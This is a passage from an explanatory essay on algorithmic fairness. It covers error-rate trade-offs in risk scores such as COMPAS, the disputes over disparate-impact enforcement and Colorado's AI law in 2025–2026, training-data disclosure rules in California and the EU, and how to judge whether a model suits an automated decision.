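A person in group A who would never have faced another charge is four times as likely to be on the high-risk list as a similar person in group B. The model uses its evidence equally well in both groups, and the difference comes entirely from the groups' different base rates.

The court could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% by wrongly flagging 160 people instead of 40, but then only half of B's flags would be right, compared with 80% of A's. Or it could lower A's rate to 5% while keeping 80% of A's flags right, but the identity implies that the model would then catch only 100 of the 500 people in A with the outcome. Predictive parity and equal error rates are compatible only if the base rates are equal or the flags are never wrong. Even a perfect model would flag 50% of A and 20%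 of B, so it would fail the test of equal selection rates.

How much an error-rate gap matters depends on what happens to the people the model flags. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives low-risk defendants the minimum penalty and high-risk defendants the maximum. If the maximum is 12 months longer, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve 2.4 extra months on average, and those in group B serve 0.6. But some tools direct extra support to people with high scores. The US federal courts' Post Conviction Risk Assessment, for example, guides efforts to reduce risk during supervision. A false positive there may bring someone help they didn't need, and the group with more false positives could be better off.

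### The COMPAS dispute

These measures became publicly controversial in 2016, when Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

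Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for Black and white defendants. Flores and colleagues found the scores well calibrated. Chouldechova checked these claims on 6,150 of the defendants, 3,696 Black and 2,454 white, and found that both sides' factual claims were correct. The scores were approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at every high-risk cutoff from 4 upward on the ten-point scale, but the error rates were unequal across the whole range of cutoffs.

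The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those rates, the identity implies that the false positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants if a high-risk label had been equally reliable for both races and COMPAS had missed the same share of reoffenders in each. The actual ratio was higher mainly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

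Some critics of ProPublica thought its cutoff was too low and preferred 7. Chouldechova found large gaps at 7 too. She also pointed out that such a high cutoff misses more reoffenders, although published estimates put the cost of a missed reoffender at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false alarm.

Mathematically, Northpointe could not have fixed the error rates and kept everything else the same, but that doesn't show that courts were right to use the scores, or that a reliable label matters more than an equal chance of avoiding a wrong one. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, "not a statistical one". The records also show who faced a new charge rather than who committed a new crime, so the 51% and 39% could partly reflect where police patrol.

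### Each measure assumes something about the records

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argue in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) that the choice between fairness measures depends on assumptions about how well the data reflect what the decision-maker cares about. They divide a decision into three spaces. The construct space contains what the decision-maker cares about, such as an applicant's ability. The observed space contains what someone can measure, such as test scores. The decision space contains the results, such as offers of admission. Nobody can see the construct space, so every claim that a decision is fair relies on an assumption about how well the measurements reflect it.

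One assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are close to the truth for everyone. A college that believes this can be fair by treating applicants with similar records similarly. If one group has lower scores on average, it will get fewer places, and under this assumption that is correct.

The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups are essentially the same in the construct space, so any large difference in the records comes from how they were measured. Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, the American college entrance test, worked differently for African-American students. A college that believes its measurements are distorted in this way can make the groups' outcomes equal, and the researchers prove that this avoids discrimination if the assumption is true. If the assumption is false, the policy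 discriminates against the group that actually performs better, because its members get worse decisions than less able people in other groups.

*Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of methods for ordering people or items, uses assumptions called worldviews to classify techniques by whether they aim at equal treatment or equal outcomes.

The critics' charge is stronger here than anywhere else in fairness work. A developer who equalises selection rates treats group differences in the records as errors or as differences that should not count. Whether that is right for crime, credit or school results is among the most disputed questions in politics. An engineer at a bank may answer it by choosing a penalty term, perhaps without noticing, and the bank's customers may never find out. Friedler and colleagues find that virtually all methods of algorithmic fairness rest on such assumptions, mostly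 without stating them.

A developer who applies no constraint also makes an assumption, which is that the records reflect real differences in offending. Suppose that 30% of the young men in each of two towns commit an offence, and police record two-thirds of the offenders in the first town and one-third in the second. The records will show rates of 20% and 10%. An unconstrained model will score men from the first town as twice as risky, and it will look accurate in every test against the records. The records would be the same if the true rates were 20% and 10% and police caught every offender, but only then would it be right to train on them without adjustment.

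Equal error rates have the same problem, because the developer counts errors against the recorded outcomes. In the first case, many of the apparent false positives in the second town would be offenders the police never caught.

The choice depends on evidence as well as ideology, because surveys of crime victims, or repeat tests under better conditions, can show how inaccurate a record is. Friedler and colleagues also allow for a case between the two worldviews, in which groups really do differ but biased measurement exaggerates the difference. In that case, neither an unconstrained model nor one with equal selection rates is correct.

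Their second version of "we're all equal" is harder to test. Here the groups do differ, but because of circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school, so the decision-maker should ignore the difference. Whether to ignore it is a moral judgment that depends on the task. A college might reasonably make allowances for a bad school when judging an applicant's potential, but a hospital hiring a surgeon would want to know how well the applicant operates today.

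### Objections to the standard constraints

Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, first released in 2018, that the popular constraints are poor guides to whether a decision is fair and can harm the people they are meant to protect. Their objection to equal error rates goes further than Chouldechova's identity because it applies even if a court knows everyone's risk exactly.

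For example, a hypothetical court scores 1,000 defendants from a city's north side and 1,000 from its south side. On the north side, 500 people have a 60% risk of reoffending and 500 have a 20% risk. On the south side, 200 have a 60% risk and 800 have a 20% risk. The court detains everyone whose risk is above 50%. People with the same risk get the same decision wherever they live, yet the false positive rate is 33% on the north side and 11% on the south side. The rates differ because more people on the north side are above the cutoff, including more who would not have reoffended.

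To equalise the two rates, the court could detain 200 extra people from the south side whose risk is only 20%, while releasing everyone from the north side with the same risk. Or it could release about two-thirds of the north-side defendants whose risk is 60%. Detaining low-risk people to equalise a statistic is hard to defend. Releasing the 60%-risk defendants may be easier to defend, but if they reoffend, many of their victims will probably be their neighbours.

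Corbett-Davies and colleagues also criticise the rule that a model must ignore protected characteristics. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Chouldechova mentions early findings that the federal courts' tool was calibrated by race but not by sex, and ignoring sex can produce this kind of miscalibration. Scoring models sometimes can't be both blind to group membership and as accurate as possible, which is a problem for critics who want both.

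Calibration isn't enough to make a model fair either. A lender could score applicants only by the average default rate in their postcode and ignore their income and payment history. If people of different races within each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race. But a reliable borrower in a poor area would be refused a loan that a better model would have approved. A lender could also deliberately score applicants this way to exclude a minority group.

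Corbett-Davies and colleagues prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treat people with similar risks alike. This is a sensible default, but it depends heavily on the records measuring the right thing. An accurate prediction of the wrong target can be badly unfair, as when a health-care algorithm used patients' costs as a proxy for their medical needs. Setting a single risk threshold for detention also fixes how many wrongful detentions a court will accept to prevent one crime, and accurate predictions can't determine what that number should be.

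A large gap in error rates can still be a useful warning. It may come only from different base rates, as in the two-sided city, but it may also mean that the model has too little information about one group. A developer can find out which by investigating the gap, but automatically equalising the error rates may hide the fault.

#### Equally accurate models with smaller gaps

Another reply is that developers often don't have to give up any accuracy. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas point out in *Model Multiplicity* (2022) that many different models can be equally accurate on the same task. Two lending models might each be right about 85% of applicants but wrong about different people, and one might approve far fewer women. A bank that trains only one model, or keeps whichever is a fraction of a point more accurate, may therefore create a gap that it could have avoided while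 losing little or no accuracy.

Developers can search for a better alternative by training many versions with different inputs or settings, discarding those that are noticeably less accurate, and comparing the group gaps among the rest. They need fresh data to confirm the result, because the best of several hundred models on one test set may have scored well by chance. Chouldechova's identity still applies to every model in the search, and one with a much smaller gap may not exist. If one does, the bank can adopt it without settling whether the recorded differences are real, which makes this the least ideological of the methods. Someone who thinks a company should never take race into account could still object to using the racial gap to choose a model.

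### Washington turns against disparate-impact rules

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination, and avoiding one can make it harder to avoid the other in a scoring model. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, such as by setting a separate threshold for each race. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when it disadvantages one group more and the organisation can't justify it. A single threshold that flags 50% of one group and 20% of another could qualify. In employment cases, a worker can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with a smaller impact, so searching for alternative models also has a legal purpose.

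In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws to the extent that they include disparate-impact liability. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule on lending, which states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims (Bradley Arant Boult Cummings, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, 2026). Opponents sued in May, arguing that the rule contradicts fifty years of practice.

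The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed on 7 August, saying it would drop such claims. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026) reports the decision and lists similar moves by the housing and justice departments. The FTC argues that the theory has no natural limit, because almost any policy "affects different groups differently". It will still pursue disparate treatment in lending.

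These steps change who enforces the law more than what the law says. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* explains that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, and that neither an agency nor a president can repeal it. A rejected job applicant can still sue over a hiring model. This makes a company's duties more confusing, since a model that no federal agency would challenge might still break a state law or cause the company to lose a private lawsuit.

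### Colorado's law and the lawsuit against it

Colorado passed the broadest of those state laws in 2024. SB 24-205 covered AI used in "consequential decisions" about jobs, housing, credit, insurance and other matters. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact, but did not prescribe a fairness measure. Legislators postponed its effective date from February to June 2026 after a special session in which they could agree only on a delay, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). A working group of businesses, consumer advocates and public bodies then negotiated a replacement.

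In Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, Trump claimed that Colorado's law could "force AI models to produce false results" and told the FTC to explain how federal law might override such state laws. xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, partly on free-speech grounds, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. The department argued that the law distorted models' outputs and forced developers to "discriminate based on race, sex, religion" and other characteristics, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) report in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department also objected to the law allowing discrimination that promotes diversity.

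The law changed before the court had to decide whether any of this was true. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked for a pause because the legislature might replace the law. The court granted it on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, so the original law never took effect.

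The new law deals mainly with information and procedure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes requirements for transparency, documentation and consumer rights when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision. EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation, says in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the replacement removed many of the disputed provisions, which could leave the court with little or nothing to decide. But Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit was still pending in October.

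Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, published draft rules for the new law on 6 October and held a hearing on them on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. It said that Weiser's assurance that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" doesn't bind anyone (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). In late November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the law's starting date.

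### Does a fairness rule force false outputs?

The FTC has taken up the order's claim about false results and extended it to Colorado's new law. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which a company deceives consumers if it distorts a model's outputs to achieve "undisclosed ideological objectives". It said Colorado's law appears to coerce companies into doing so. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning that developers have a motive to alter outputs if they might be liable for customers' discriminatory use of their products, and that intending to obey a state law is no defence to deception.

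Whether an output becomes false depends on what the developer changes.

| Change | Effect on the scores | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One new threshold for everybody | None | Different for people between the old and new thresholds |
| A separate threshold for each group | None | People with the same score can get different decisions |
| Reweighting or a penalty | Scores move away from the recorded rates | Different wherever a score crosses the threshold |
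| Another model of equal accuracy | Some rise and some fall, with no overall loss of accuracy | Different for some people |

If a model gives a borrower a 20% chance of default, moving the bank's lending threshold changes how much risk the bank will accept but doesn't affect the accuracy of the prediction. The threshold would affect accuracy if the product showed a label instead of a score and the seller had promised that "high risk" meant a particular probability. Separate thresholds would then make the label mean a different probability for each group.

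The order's objection does have merit for reweighting and penalties. In the example of groups A and B, a penalty with λ = 1 changed the scores from 50% and 20% to 40% and 30%. If the records are accurate, both new scores are wrong, and a court that relies on them will underestimate the risk in group A and overestimate it in group B.

If the records are wrong, the adjusted scores may be closer to the truth. In the two towns where the true rate was 30%, a strong penalty would turn the recorded 20% and 10% into scores of about 15% for both. The comparison between the towns would then be right, and the second town's score would be closer to 30%, but the first town's would be further away. Correcting the police records would be better than forcing the scores together.

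In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group for low-income people, accuses the FTC of claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. That claim would be wrong, because fixing errors that affect one group can improve accuracy. But some attempts do reduce accuracy, such as penalising a model for the gap between groups' average scores whenever the groups really differ in what the model is meant to predict.

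The word "force" overstated what Colorado's original law required. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the law did not expressly require ideological bias, only measures against algorithmic discrimination, and a company could have taken such measures without altering any score. The FTC's worry about incentives is more plausible for developers than for their customers. The customer, such as a bank or employer, normally sets the threshold, so a developer who fears being sued over a customer's decisions may be tempted to change the scores instead. Even if the developer does change them, the FTC accepts that honest and prominent disclosure can prevent deception. A developer could state that it has adjusted its scores and also supply the unadjusted ones.

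The Justice Department's complaint about equal treatment is harder to answer than its complaint about falsehood. Using a separate threshold for each race doesn't change any predictions, but two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their race. Defenders can reply that the scores may reflect unequal measurement. The dispute then returns to the evidence about how the records were made.

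## What a record of training data can and cannot show

The provenance of a set of records includes evidence about how someone made it, and laws in California and the European Union now require AI developers to publish some of that evidence for their training data. A complete record would show whether a particular book, person, group or test question was in the training data, but not what later adjustment did to the model or whether the model suits a particular decision. Most of the summaries that large developers publish are too general to show even what was in the data.

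### Five parts of provenance

Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example trains a model on its own past appeals. To document the source, it would list the offices and years the files came from. It should record licence and consent separately, because a licence comes from whoever owns the rights to the files and consent comes from the people they describe. The state may own the files, but the claimants never agreed to let anyone train a model on their medical histories. The agency should also record who is represented, for example by counting the appeals that involved an interpreter.

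Filtering can change that representation without changing the list of sources. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied C4, a cleaned copy of part of the web that many developers have used for pre-training. Its makers dropped every page containing a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. Among documents that a classifier sorted by dialect, this removed 42% of those in African American English, 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, and about 6% of those in white-aligned English.

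The last part is who labelled the data. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues asked people with different politics to rate the toxicity of posts. More conservative raters were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A company that reports only that "human annotators" labelled its data leaves out who they were, which could affect every moderation decision its model makes.

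### Datasheets, data cards and audits

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed a standard form for such records in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018. They took the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing its test results and recommended uses. The form's questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, labelling, distribution and upkeep, including whether the people in the data consented and how much the collectors were paid. Google researchers later developed data cards, which are shorter summaries for readers with different levels of expertise.

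Both depend on what the dataset's makers know and are willing to write down. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, therefore checks records against original sources. In its first audit, released in 2023, it traced more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time, and their error rates were above 50%. A developer who relied on those sites in good faith could easily have broken a licence.

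The group's 2024 audit, *Consent in Crisis*, examined 14,000 web domains. Within a year, website owners had used their instruction files for web crawlers to put more than 5% of C4's text, and more than 28% of its most actively maintained sources, fully off limits. A record of consent therefore needs a collection date, because a site that allowed crawling in 2022 may have forbidden it by 2024.

A third audit, presented in 2025, covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the underlying content carried non-commercial restrictions. A dataset's own licence is therefore a poor guide to whether a company may use its contents. The auditors also found that the geographical and linguistic balance of datasets had not significantly improved since 2013.

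Developers have become more secretive. Companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual academic scorecard, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the most opaque areas. The index changed some questions and added companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

### California's AB 2013

California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data since 1 January 2026. It applies to systems released since 2022 that Californians can use, whether free or paid. A model that only gives loan applicants a risk score doesn't generate text or images, so the law apparently wouldn't cover it.

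The law lists twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, when the developer collected them and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. It counts fine-tuning as training, so it covers post-training data. Developers must also state whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why. This requirement is the most relevant to the claim that fairness work builds a worldview into models, because a company that removed text to make its model less biased would probably have to disclose that. For labelled data, however, a developer must describe only the types of labels, not the people who applied them.

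The first summaries are very general. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. An illustrator could not use it to find out whether OpenAI had trained on a particular drawing, nor could a political scientist use it to estimate the balance of opinion in the data.

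#### xAI's challenge

xAI sued at the end of December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company also argues that the law is too vague and compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.

One of xAI's arguments is that by targeting the data, California "indirectly attempts to influence the viewpoints" of the company's models. Judge Jesus Bernal rejected this argument in March 2026, when he refused to block the law. He found nothing in the law's wording to suggest such a plan. He wrote that some customers may avoid a model because they think its data is politically biased, but that they are entitled to do so. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes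 the ruling at length.

Bernal seems right about the wording. Public pressure could still lead a company to change its sources, but almost any disclosure about a product can create such pressure. xAI has a stronger argument when it questions how useful the summaries are. It says that even a partial list could help rivals choose data, but doubts that consumers would gain anything. Both could be true, since a rival's engineers can learn from a list that means little to an ordinary user. Bernal thought it implausible that no consumer could use the information, but he accepted that the case might eventually show that its value is limited. He also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end.

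The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. California argued that the summaries help people work out where a system's biases might come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state, arguing that a few large companies control what the public knows about these systems. Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that, as of 28 November, the court had not published a decision and the law still applied.

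### The EU's public summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The summary covers every stage from pre-training to post-training, but not documents that a chatbot retrieves while answering.

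Companies must name large public datasets, identify the AI models that generated synthetic training data, and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. For commercially licensed data, they need only confirm that they used some and state whether it was text, images or another type.

The form omits details that matter for political slant. Companies don't have to disclose the exact mix of their sources. For the amount of text, they choose one of three size ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Olmo 3, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, would fall in the same range as a model trained on about 2 billion. Companies must also describe how they removed illegal content, but the form doesn't cover other choices about what to keep, such as selecting text to make a model more capable.

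The third gap affects small datasets. A company must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type that the company used. If a company downloaded Olmo 3's 4-terabyte pre-training collection and its 3-gigabyte fine-tuning set, the threshold would be about 120 gigabytes. The company would have to name the pre-training collection but could describe the fine-tuning set in general terms. Yet the fine-tuning set was the most politically lopsided of those that Ceron and colleagues measured.

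#### What companies have published

The duty took effect in August 2025, a year before the EU's AI Office could enforce it. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggests that companies took advantage of the delay. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft, and scored all five on up to 242 points.

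The Swiss model family Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. To a question about whether the company had used public data, it answered that Microsoft "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". (The researchers weren't sure that Microsoft meant the document as its official summary.)

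A high score doesn't necessarily mean readers learn much about the data. The image company Bria scored 95% for usefulness, but it trained only on licensed material, and the form requires very little information about that. A summary may also cover only the last part of a model's training. Blankvoort and colleagues gave good marks for transparency to Bielik, a Polish model fine-tuned from one of Mistral's. Under the Commission's rules, a company that modifies another's model documents only the data it added, and in January Mistral had apparently published nothing about the rest of the training data.

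By August the large companies had begun to comply. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was publishing summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* describes the summaries from Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI as hard to find. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent those requests on 24 August. The office can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

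### Article 10 and high-risk systems

Article 10 of the same act sets a standard for the data itself in high-risk systems, which include many of the models that score people for jobs, credit or policing. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure, so a hospital supplier that used past costs to represent medical need would have to say so.

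| Part of provenance | California's AB 2013 | EU public summary | EU Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Sources or owners of datasets | Large public datasets; top scraped domains | Origin of the data and how the developer collected it |
| Licence and consent | Whether the developer bought or licensed it; any copyrighted or personal data | Whether any was licensed; use of customers' data; respect for copyright opt-outs | Original purpose of collecting personal data |
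| Representation | General characteristics | Languages; regional or demographic details where practicable | Must be representative enough for the intended use |
| Filtering | Whether and why the developer modified the data | Removal of illegal content | Cleaning and other preparation |
| Labelling | Types of labels | General description of human-labelled data | Labelling methods |
| Main audience | Public | Public | Regulators |

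None of the Article 10 duties apply yet. The EU amended the act in July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products.

The amendment also makes it easier to check data for missing groups. A lender can't check whether its data under-represents an ethnic minority unless it knows applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts it from collecting. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the new text extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

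### Is bias a data problem?

These laws rest on the assumption that knowing about the data helps explain a model's faults. In June 2020, Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru argued publicly about how much it explains. LeCun was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written the datasheets proposal. The argument began after PULSE, a Duke University program, turned a pixelated photo of Barack Obama into a sharp picture of a white man.

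LeCun wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the network behind PULSE had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru replied that "you can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias", and objected that researchers kept ignoring the scholars who had explained this many times. In later posts, LeCun accepted that bias could have other causes too.

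PULSE shows why both had a point. Many different sharp faces shrink to the same pixelated image, so the program searches the faces its network can generate for one that fits. The training photos influence which faces are easy to find, as LeCun argued. But the artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces from the same network just by starting the search from different random points. A datasheet for the photos would have revealed the shortage of Black faces, but not the effect of the search or the designers' decision to show one guess instead of several.

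Sara Hooker, then at Google, developed the argument about design in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021). She pointed out that developers often can't fix the data, because they can't foresee every characteristic that matters and don't have labels for all of them. They do control the model's design, and design choices that barely change its average accuracy can greatly affect particular groups.

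Her main example is compression, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. It tends to do the most damage to what the model learned from rare examples. Suppose a test set has 950 people from a majority and 50 from a minority, and compression raises the error rate for the minority from 10% to 30%. Those ten extra mistakes lower overall accuracy by only one percentage point, so a developer who checks only the average might release the model. Some privacy techniques have a similar effect because they limit how much the model can learn from any one record.

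Hooker's argument means that two developers could publish identical training-data records and still release models that treat people differently. Data still matters, because compression would do less harm to a minority if the data included more of its members.

### What a full record would settle

A developer's complete public record of its training data would include every document with its source and terms, every filter, every label, and enough detail about the people involved to count how many belong to each group.

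| Issue | What the record would show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Whether a work was in the data and how the developer got it | Whether the law allowed the use |
| Privacy | Whether it included someone's personal information | Whether the model can reproduce it |
| Missing groups | How many examples came from each group | Whether the model makes more errors about that group |
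| Contamination | Whether it contained the questions used to test the model | How much that raised the score |

A record would help the benefits agency most in checking for contamination. The agency could search a full record for the old appeals it used to test the second supplier's model. If it found neither the rulings nor reworded versions of them, it could rule out memorisation and trust the test result more.

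In a copyright dispute, a record of training data would show whether a company had copied a particular work, which is the hardest fact for an outsider to prove. An author who suspects that a company copied a novel can now do little more than prompt the model and hope that it repeats a passage. Neither disclosure law would solve this, since California requires only a high-level summary and the European Commission doesn't require companies to list individual works. The Commission does recommend that companies tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from a particular web domain.

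### What it would leave open

Even a complete list of preference judgments would not show what preference training did to a model. The same judgments can produce very different models depending on the training settings, as in the rent-control example. An outsider would also need those settings and the original model to predict the result, and testing the finished model would be simpler.

The record also would not change when an operator edits a system prompt, as xAI did with Grok. A company must update its EU summary every six months if it trains the model further, or sooner if the new data makes a material difference. Editing a prompt doesn't trigger an update, because it involves no training.

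A scoring model can be trained on accurate data and still have the wrong target variable, as when a hospital's model predicts patients' costs instead of their need for care. If the record of the training data names the target, an attentive reader might notice the problem, which is a good reason to include it. But deciding whether cost is an acceptable stand-in for need requires evidence about patients' health that the training data may not contain.

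A record of training data also cannot show how well a model will perform in a new setting. If a supplier trained a model on Colorado appeals, Nevada officials could see from the record that the appeals were decided under laws different from their own. They would still have to test the model on Nevada cases to find out how many it gets wrong.

### Tracing a slant to its source

The best argument for disclosure is that, without it, outsiders can't tell an inherited slant from one that a developer added. Ceron and colleagues could compare text with models only because a few developers had released their training collections. Of the three model families they chose, only Olmo 3 had the data and saved versions needed to follow a slant from pre-training through post-training. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can do this for those companies' main chatbots. Critics who suspect deliberate tuning and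 defenders who blame the web are therefore arguing without seeing the evidence, and a company that had added no slant would struggle to prove it.

Ceron and colleagues want policymakers to require more detail about pre-training data, including why developers selected it. Even the EU's domain lists could help, because an outsider could use a published list to try a rough version of the researchers' check on the politics of news sites. The list doesn't show how much text came from each site, so a newspaper with a million articles would count the same as one with ten thousand.

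Publishing the full training data could expose personal information, give rivals the results of expensive research and help propagandists choose which websites to fill with text. Developers could avoid much of this by publishing totals for each stage of training and letting independent researchers search the full data under confidentiality rules. To trace a slant, those researchers would also need the base model and copies saved after each later stage, which neither California nor the EU requires companies to publish.

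## Judging whether a model suits a particular automated decision

Even a complete record of a model's training data doesn't show whether the model is fit for a given decision, and some systems that organisations rely on don't work at all. Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that debates about AI ethics too often assume that the products work.

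One study sorted 283 reported failures into four kinds: tasks no model could do, such as detecting criminality from a face; engineering mistakes; breakdowns after launch; and false or misleading claims about what a product can do. The cases came mainly from a database of incidents and controversies, so they show how systems fail but not how often.

Fairness work can make the same assumption. Raji and colleagues point out that audits of hiring tools mostly check the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The audits rarely test whether the tool picks good employees, so a tool that selected applicants at random would normally pass.

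Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, therefore put validity before fairness. A model is valid if it predicts what its users think it predicts. They also object to checklists of things to do before release, because a checklist assumes that the organisation will release the model. Their own questions start with whether it should use a model at all. Combined with the other research on the subject, they suggest this procedure:

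1. Name the decision and the people who bear each kind of error.
2. Check that the target variable measures what matters.
3. Test the model's accuracy on the people it will judge.
4. Weigh the cost of each error and set the threshold.
5. Compare the result with the present procedure.
6. Provide an appeal and keep checking the model after launch.

An organisation should follow these steps in order, because a carefully chosen threshold is no use if the model predicts the wrong thing.

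### The decision and the target

In 2014 the BBC found that some foreign students in Britain had other people sit their English tests. The testing company, ETS, then used voice recognition to look for cheats. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling the visas of people with invalid results, although it lacked the expertise to check those results. Experts later put the error rate at between 1% and 30%. If those rates apply to the invalid results, between about 340 and 10,000 of them were wrong. The department was under pressure to catch cheats, while the harm from false accusations fell on the students. Nobody had decided beforehand how many innocent students it was acceptable to remove.

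Coston and colleagues suggest checking the target variable by imagining an oracle that can answer any question about the future. A child-welfare office deciding whether to investigate a report of abuse would ask the oracle whether the child will come to harm. The office's database can only show whether someone reported the family again or whether the office later removed the child. The project page for Wang, Kapoor and colleagues' *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) lists similar gaps in systems that organisations have used.

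| System and decision | What matters | What the model predicts | How the two can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: release before trial | Risk of crime or of missing court | A new arrest or a missed court date | Police don't catch every offender |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool: investigating a family | Harm to a child | Foster care or repeated reports | Neighbours and officials report some families more readily |
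| HireVue: inviting or hiring an applicant | Job performance | A measure of success in the job, such as sales | A top seller may drive colleagues away |
| Navigate: offering help to a student | Risk of dropping out | Staying enrolled or graduating | A student may simply be moving to another city |

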